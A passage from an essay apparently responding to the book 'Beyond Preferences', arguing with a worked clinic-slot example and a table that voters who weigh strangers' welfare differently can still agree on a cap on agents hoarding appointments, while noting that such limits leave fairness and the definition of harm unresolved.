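*Beyond Preferences* claims that people will find it far easier to agree on norms than on a measure for comparing everybody's preferences. The clinic example supports this. Holding five slots instead of one is worth 3 units to Ana and leaves four strangers 2 units worse off each. Suppose that holding two slots instead of one is worth 1 unit to her and leaves one stranger 2 units worse off. One voter thinks a stranger should count 0.4 times as much as the owner, another thinks 0.7 times as much, and a third thinks they should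 count equally. Each voter would score the options as follows, compared with holding one slot.

| Weight on each stranger | One slot | Two slots | Five slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |

All three would ban holding five slots, although they disagree about how much strangers matter. They would also disagree about whether to allow two, but each would prefer a limit of one or two to letting agents hold five. A city could settle the number by majority vote without asking anyone to accept a full set of weights. A voter who gave strangers' welfare a weight of only 0.3 would oppose the ban, so even this limit requires some agreement about how much strangers' welfare matters.

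A limit needs less agreement partly because it settles fewer questions. Below the limit, agents can still put their owners first, and small harms can add up. A thousand trucks could each meet their emissions limit and still fill the street with fumes. A ban on hoarding also wouldn't make Ana give her only slot to a patient with a more dangerous mole. Someone who wanted an impartial assistant would find the ban inadequate, while someone who thought owners should usually come first might find it sufficient, but both can vote for it without resolving that disagreement.

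People also have to agree on what counts as harm. In the comments under Hanson's review, one writer argued that putting a negative weight on harming others is the same as putting a large positive weight on helping them. Another replied that a rule can weigh losses from the status quo differently from gains. The reply is right, but somebody then has to define the status quo. The truck harms the child if the status quo is a street with clean air, but a new fee harms the driver if it is a street that trucks have used for 30 years. The city therefore still has to answer Krier's question about who starts with the right.
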